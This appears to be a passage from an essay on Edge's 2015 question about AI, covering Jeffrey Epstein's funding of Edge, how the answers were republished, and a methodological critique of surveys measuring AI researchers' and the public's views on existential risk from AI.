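Jeffrey Epstein was Edge's largest donor. BuzzFeed News examined Edge's tax filings in 2019 and found that foundations associated with him gave $638,000 of the nearly $857,000 it received in donations between 2001 and 2017, about three-quarters of the total. Some of this money arrived after his 2008 conviction for sex offences. The last recorded gift was $30,000 in 2015. Scientific American's *Why did Jeffrey Epstein cultivate famous scientists?*, published in 2026, gave the same total and described him as Edge's major funder.

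Many contributors to the 2015 question had never had anything to do with him, and Morozov asked how many of them even knew about the funding. Writing for Edge, attending one of its dinners or appearing on a mailing list in the released files does not imply wrongdoing. Scientific American said there were no reports of wrongdoing at Edge's events. Brockman did not respond to either publication's requests for comment.

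From 2005 Edge's foundation also earned about $1.48 million from book contracts, so Epstein's money made up a little over a quarter of its combined income from donations and books. The book income would have covered the roughly $1.27 million spent on running the website and office over the whole period, but not also the $706,000 spent on travel, conferences and meetings. The annual question, which produced a book nearly every year, could therefore more or less pay for itself, while the dinners and conferences needed a donor. Edge held the last of what it called its billionaires' dinners in March 2015.

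According to Civic Intelligence, a website that publishes data from nonprofits' tax filings, Edge took in $217,107 in 2014 and spent $169,224, so it was not short of money when Brockman was choosing the AI question. Its revenue in 2015 was $316,482, and Epstein's gift was less than a tenth of that. Brockman asked three more annual questions after the gifts stopped.

No evidence connects the funding to the 2015 question. Epstein had answered the annual question in some earlier years, but he is not among the 2015 contributors. The released correspondence contains one topic suggestion from him, dated 4 April 2016, more than a year after the AI answers came out. He proposed asking which accepted scientific dogma was on the shakiest ground. Brockman (2016) answered that this was very close to the 2014 question and sent him a link to it. Epstein, a donor, felt free to make suggestions, so he may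 have made others. He had apparently not been following the annual questions very closely.

Epstein's money could have affected the collection less directly. A circle like Brockman's meets new people and keeps existing members interested through dinners and conferences, and Epstein paid for a large part of these events. Some of the 192 may have been on the mailing list in December 2014 because they had enjoyed a conference several years earlier. That would help explain who was in the pool, but it would not show what they thought about AI.

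## How the collection was used afterwards, and what surveys found

Newspaper editors were the first people to reuse the answers, and they had to cut 131,500 words down to a page or two. Edge lists the contributors whom four newspapers chose in January 2015:

| Newspaper | Contributors |
|---|---|
| Süddeutsche Zeitung (Germany) | Susan Blackmore, Douglas Coupland, Brian Eno, Daniel Everett, David Gelernter, Alison Gopnik, Seth Lloyd, Thomas Metzinger, Peter Norvig |
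| El Mundo (Spain) | Nick Bostrom, Daniel Dennett, Steven Pinker, Frank Wilczek |
| Nova 24 (Italy) | Giulio Boccaletti, Nicholas Carr, Coupland, Juan Enriquez, Haim Harari, Joichi Ito, Kevin Kelly, Norvig, Tomaso Poggio, Carlo Rovelli, Paul Saffo, Frank Tipler |
| La Nación (Argentina) | Thomas Bass, Carr, Paul Davies, Pamela McCorduck, Irene Pepperberg, Pinker |

In all, the four newspapers chose 27 people, about one in seven of the contributors. Of these, only Norvig and Poggio were among the nineteen AI researchers. One newspaper chose Bostrom, but none chose Russell, Tegmark, Omohundro or Yudkowsky, so most of their readers never saw the best arguments for worrying.

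El Mundo had introduced its selection with Hawking's warning, but the Süddeutsche did not mention him.

### The Süddeutsche's page and later readers

Süddeutsche Zeitung (2015) gave the answers a page of its arts section on Friday 16 January, and announced that Edge would put more than 100 of them online the next day. The headline, "Roboter essen Seele auf" ("Robots eat up the soul"), played on the German title of Fassbinder's film *Fear Eats the Soul*. A caption split the debate into pessimists, who fear that machines will seize power, and optimists, who hope that a synthetic mind will awaken.

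The caption probably came from the paper's own contributor to the collection. Kreye (2015), in *A John Henry Moment*, described the same hope and fear in very similar words, but he called them dogmas and complained that both were distractions, a criticism the caption left out. He thought the real issue was a contest like the one in the American folk tale of John Henry, who beats a steam-powered hammer at drilling and dies.

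Few of the nine answers fit either camp. Blackmore, a psychologist, came closest to the pessimists. She thought software was already evolving beyond anyone's control, and that people might end up like the mitochondrion, which was once an independent cell and now supplies energy inside a larger one. Metzinger, a philosopher, asked whether a truly intelligent machine would need the ability to suffer. Eno, a musician, listed the things he did not understand about a morning at his cottage, from the oil in his heating to the supermarket. He concluded that people had lived happily for thousands of years with an artificial intelligence made up of other people's skills.

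Other writers treated the collection as a source of expert opinion. The press notices Edge collected include a May 2015 business article that turned to Edge's "brain trust" for "well-informed prognostication" about computers at work. A Spanish article in February had reported no agreement on whether to fear thinking machines, but a "very broad consensus" that they would come. An early reviewer of the book went further, writing that every contributor knew a thinking computer was possible and therefore inevitable, although Gelernter and Trehub had both written that machines could not think at all.

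Pinker's passage about alpha males lasted longest. Michael Shermer, another contributor, quoted it in February 2017 as an authority against doomsday scenarios.

### The paperback, the digest and *Possible Minds*

The paperback went on sale on 6 October 2015. The publisher's description opens with Hawking's sentence, then contrasts him with others who have "trumpeted a new age of 'superintelligence'" in which smart devices extend human abilities. This is almost the opposite of how Bostrom had used the word, which was in a warning. One reviewer found in February 2016 that few contributors were as pessimistic as Hawking.

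Many of the essays had new titles. Dietterich's original title mentioned both creating and preventing an intelligence explosion, but the new one mentioned only preventing it.

MIRI (2015) published its digest of the computer professionals' essays on 1 November, and the Future of Life Institute reposted it on 20 November. In the first version, MIRI mistakenly applied Open Philanthropy's remark about "broadly representative" arguments to the book. The remark was about the discussion of Lanier's talk, and MIRI later corrected the mistake.

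Brockman (2019) returned to AI in *Possible Minds*, a collection of 25 essays. At least twelve of the contributors had answered the 2015 question. This time he gave the contributors Norbert Wiener's 1950 book *The Human Use of Human Beings* to think about. He interviewed Brooks, Gopnik and Russell on stage in San Francisco to promote the collection.

The Süddeutsche ran essays from the book as a series, which Kreye (2019) introduced in *The Overdue Debate*. In an introduction published with the series, Brockman named Musk, Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Rees and Hawking as people who had issued "dire warnings". He credited the warnings with the rise of well-funded institutes for "Nice AI". He also wanted to challenge "the prevailing digital AI narrative", and gave as much space to Wiener's fears about commercial exploitation as to self-improving machines. Edge lists eleven essays from the series, including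 Pinker's and Dennett's but not Russell's or Tallinn's.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

While the book was in preparation, bloggers compiled lists of AI researchers' views. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) pointed out that Musk, Hawking and Gates were not AI researchers and quoted some who were, beginning with Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who said that the popular fear confused intelligence with autonomy. The blog Slate Star Codex listed researchers who took the risk seriously. Neither list could show how common each view was.

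A survey can try to measure what a group thinks, because it defines the group first and asks everyone the same questions. The philosopher Vincent Müller and Bostrom had already run one, which they describe in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Etzioni organised his own in 2016, and the research group AI Impacts gives its wording and results in *Etzioni 2016 survey*. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported a larger survey, which Katja Grace and AI Impacts have since repeated.

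| Survey | Invited | Replied | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 549 people in four groups | 170 (31%) | How good or bad for humanity would machines be that can do most jobs as well as a typical person? | Bad or extremely bad: 31% (mean) |
| Etzioni, March 2016 | 193 fellows of the main American association of AI researchers | 80 (41%) | When will we achieve superintelligence? | Within 10 years: 0%; in 10–25 years: 7.5%; later: 67.5%; never: 25% |
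| Grace and colleagues, May–June 2016 | 1,634 authors at two machine-learning conferences | 352 (21%) | How good or bad would machines be that do every task better and more cheaply than people? | Extremely bad, for example extinction: 5% (median) |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 18,459 authors with working email addresses | 2,778 (15%) | How likely is AI to cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | 5% (median of the 1,321 asked in these words) |

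In an earlier survey in 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. Of those who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible and most of the rest called it substantial.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

The 31% in the table depends heavily on who replied. Müller and Bostrom wrote to people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), members of the Greek AI association, and the hundred most cited authors in AI. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences. The response rate was 65% among people from the AGI conferences and 10% among members of the Greek association.

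The groups also disagreed. On average, the philosophy group put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 35% and the AGI group at 36%, while the Greek researchers said 19% and the most cited authors 21%. Weighting each group by the number of people invited instead of the number who answered gives

(88 × 35 + 111 × 36 + 250 × 19 + 100 × 21) / 549 ≈ 25%.

So the uneven response alone added about six points, even if the people who ignored the email would have answered like their colleagues, which nobody knows. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and well-known critic of AI, refused to answer because he thought the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 others who had not replied and got three answers.

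The letter to the most cited authors mentioned that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book and gave its full title, including the word "Dangers". This was the same kind of hint as Brockman's quotation from Hawking, but weaker. Grace and colleagues avoided such hints by leaving the subject of their survey out of the invitation.

The survey also asked when the chance of human-level machines would reach 50%. Half of those who gave a year said 2040 or earlier. Among the most cited authors the median was 2050, the figure Muehlhauser had used against Smolin. Only 4% said the chance would never reach 50%. By contrast, at a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, 41% of those voting had said machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Part of the difference must come from the wording, since a machine could do most jobs without simulating every aspect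 of a human mind.

### Etzioni's poll and the objections

Etzioni quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked the fellows when "we will achieve" it. He treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, so 92.5% of the answers seemed to support his view. His article in MIT Technology Review was headlined "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

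Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review that Etzioni had not asked respondents about a threat. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years", and Etzioni had counted him among the unworried. They wrote that a danger can be distant and still serious, as with climate change. They added that Etzioni could have used the same data for the headline that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

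They were right about the question, but their own figure needs some care. They wrote that Bostrom had surveyed the hundred most cited researchers, and that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. Only 29 of the hundred had replied, so "more than half" could mean as few as fifteen people.

In his response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He still thought that his poll offered unique data and that scientists should use data to assess claims about risk. That is a good principle, but his data covered dates rather than risk.

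### What Grace and colleagues found

Grace and colleagues asked researchers directly about harm. The median respondent gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, 10% to a bad one, 20% to an extremely good one and 25% to a good one. Of the respondents, 48% wanted society to give research on reducing AI's risks a higher priority, and 12% wanted a lower one. Many of these researchers therefore agreed with the 2015 open letter without expecting a catastrophe.

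The survey results also showed how much wording can change an answer. Most of the researchers surveyed estimated when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast reached 50% after 45 years. Others estimated when every occupation would be open to full automation. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the second date should not be much later, but it was 122 years away, a difference of 77 years. Edge contributors each chose their own meaning for "think", so their answers could easily have differed by as much without any actual disagreement.

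Forecasts also varied by nationality. The median forecast for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people was 28 years away among researchers who had been undergraduates in China and 76 years among those who had studied in the United States. If the same difference existed outside machine learning, Brockman's mostly American circle would have leaned towards late dates for reasons unrelated to their arguments.

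The average chance of an extremely bad outcome was 18% in Müller and Bostrom's survey and 5% in the later one, but the 18% is a mean and the 5% is a median, so the difference doesn't show that researchers became less worried. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 62%, the median is 5% but the mean is 16%, because the one high answer raises it. The gap in the 2023 survey was almost exactly this size. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a 2026 paper about an audience at Harvard, gives that survey's median as 5% and its mean as 16.2%. Saying that AI researchers think the risk is 5% therefore leaves out a minority who think it is far higher.

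The Harvard audience shows the effect of self-selection. Before the event, their median answer to a slightly different version of the question was about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. AI had also advanced in the two years between, but most people who go to an evening about extinction are presumably interested in the subject.

People who refuse to take a survey can also bias its results. Dietterich declined to fill in the 2023 survey. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the survey's questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" perspective. If many moderate researchers also declined, the published median would be too high. In October 2025, after running the survey four times, Grace defended its method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In 2016 her team had compared respondents with a random sample of those who did not reply and found only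 small differences in seniority, citations, gender and country, but this comparison could not show whether the two groups' opinions differed.

### Newer surveys and the public

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, tried to avoid the problem Dietterich complained of. They surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in 2024 and, according to Karanam, one of the team, asked an open question: "What worries you most about AI?" About 3% named existential risk. Misinformation, lost jobs and surveillance were more common answers.

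Intelligibberish reported the result under the headline *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), but the result doesn't support that claim, because the question asked what worried people *most*. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% but sees misinformation every day could reasonably answer "misinformation", and their worry about extinction would not be recorded. Only about 4% of the researchers invited took part, so the large number of respondents is less reassuring than it looks. Still, the answers suggest that extinction was not most researchers' main worry, which a question about its probability could not have shown.

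A survey of a different group produced more pessimistic answers. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) reports that 272 people from industry, academia, government and the community, whom the university describes as experts on AI risk, judged AI to be a severe threat to national security, the financial sector and information technology. People who study a risk professionally know more about it, but they usually chose the subject because it already worried them.

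The 2023 survey is still the usual point of comparison. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* compared the survey's results with the answers of 241 AI models from 33 developers. The models were presumably trained on much human writing on the subject, perhaps including the surveys, so their answers are not an independent check.

Müller and Bostrom (2014) put their questionnaire online for the public in July 2014, asking people to complete it only once. Respondents chose themselves, and nobody could know how many people had seen the page without answering. Pew Research Center drew its August 2024 survey of American adults from a panel of people it had selected at random. Of the 5,961 panel members it approached, 5,410 (91%) answered, but that rate excludes people who had declined to join the panel. The polling centre AP-NORC (2026)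 summed up a more recent American survey in the title *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. People could hold that view because of jobs or electricity bills without ever having thought about extinction.

### What the surveys could not ask

The surveys have a clear advantage over the Edge essays because people can check their predictions later. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected machines to write high-school essays by 2026, and language models were doing so several years early. Pinker's joke that human-level AI is always 15 to 25 years away gives no fixed date to check. Surveyors can also repeat a question, as Grace did, to see whether researchers' views have changed. Brockman never asked the AI question again in the same form, and a change between his 2015 and 2019 books could reflect different authors.

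Survey percentages don't show why people answered as they did. Russell's answer to Etzioni looked the same as that of someone who thought the whole subject was silly, and it took an article to explain the difference. Dietterich doesn't appear in the 2023 results at all, but his Edge essay gives reasons that readers can dispute, which a figure like 5% does not.

A questionnaire can also record only the concerns its designers thought of. Müller and Bostrom and Grace and colleagues asked about AI's effect on humanity, but neither survey's question about outcomes included an option for Metzinger's question of whether the machines might suffer. The 186 essays are useful for finding worries that a survey should have included, though they are a poor measure of how many people were worried.

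### Signed demands in 2026

Prominent people now often state their position on AI risk by signing a specific statement. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The open letter of January 2015 had asked for research, which Norvig and Tallinn could both support for different reasons. The 2026 letter is harder to sign without accepting that AI development may need to slow down. Such a letter shows exactly how many people were willing to sign a demand but, like the Edge collection, it cannot show what everyone else in the industry thinks.

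Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown that September. Axios (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, reported that Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis backed the call. Hassabis had co-written the 2015 Edge essay in which DeepMind's founders said that human-level AI was not imminent. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It included compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. He opposed a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Sacks could object to particular rules because Amodei had proposed some, while people responding to Hawking's sentence in 2014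 had been left to argue about whether to be afraid.
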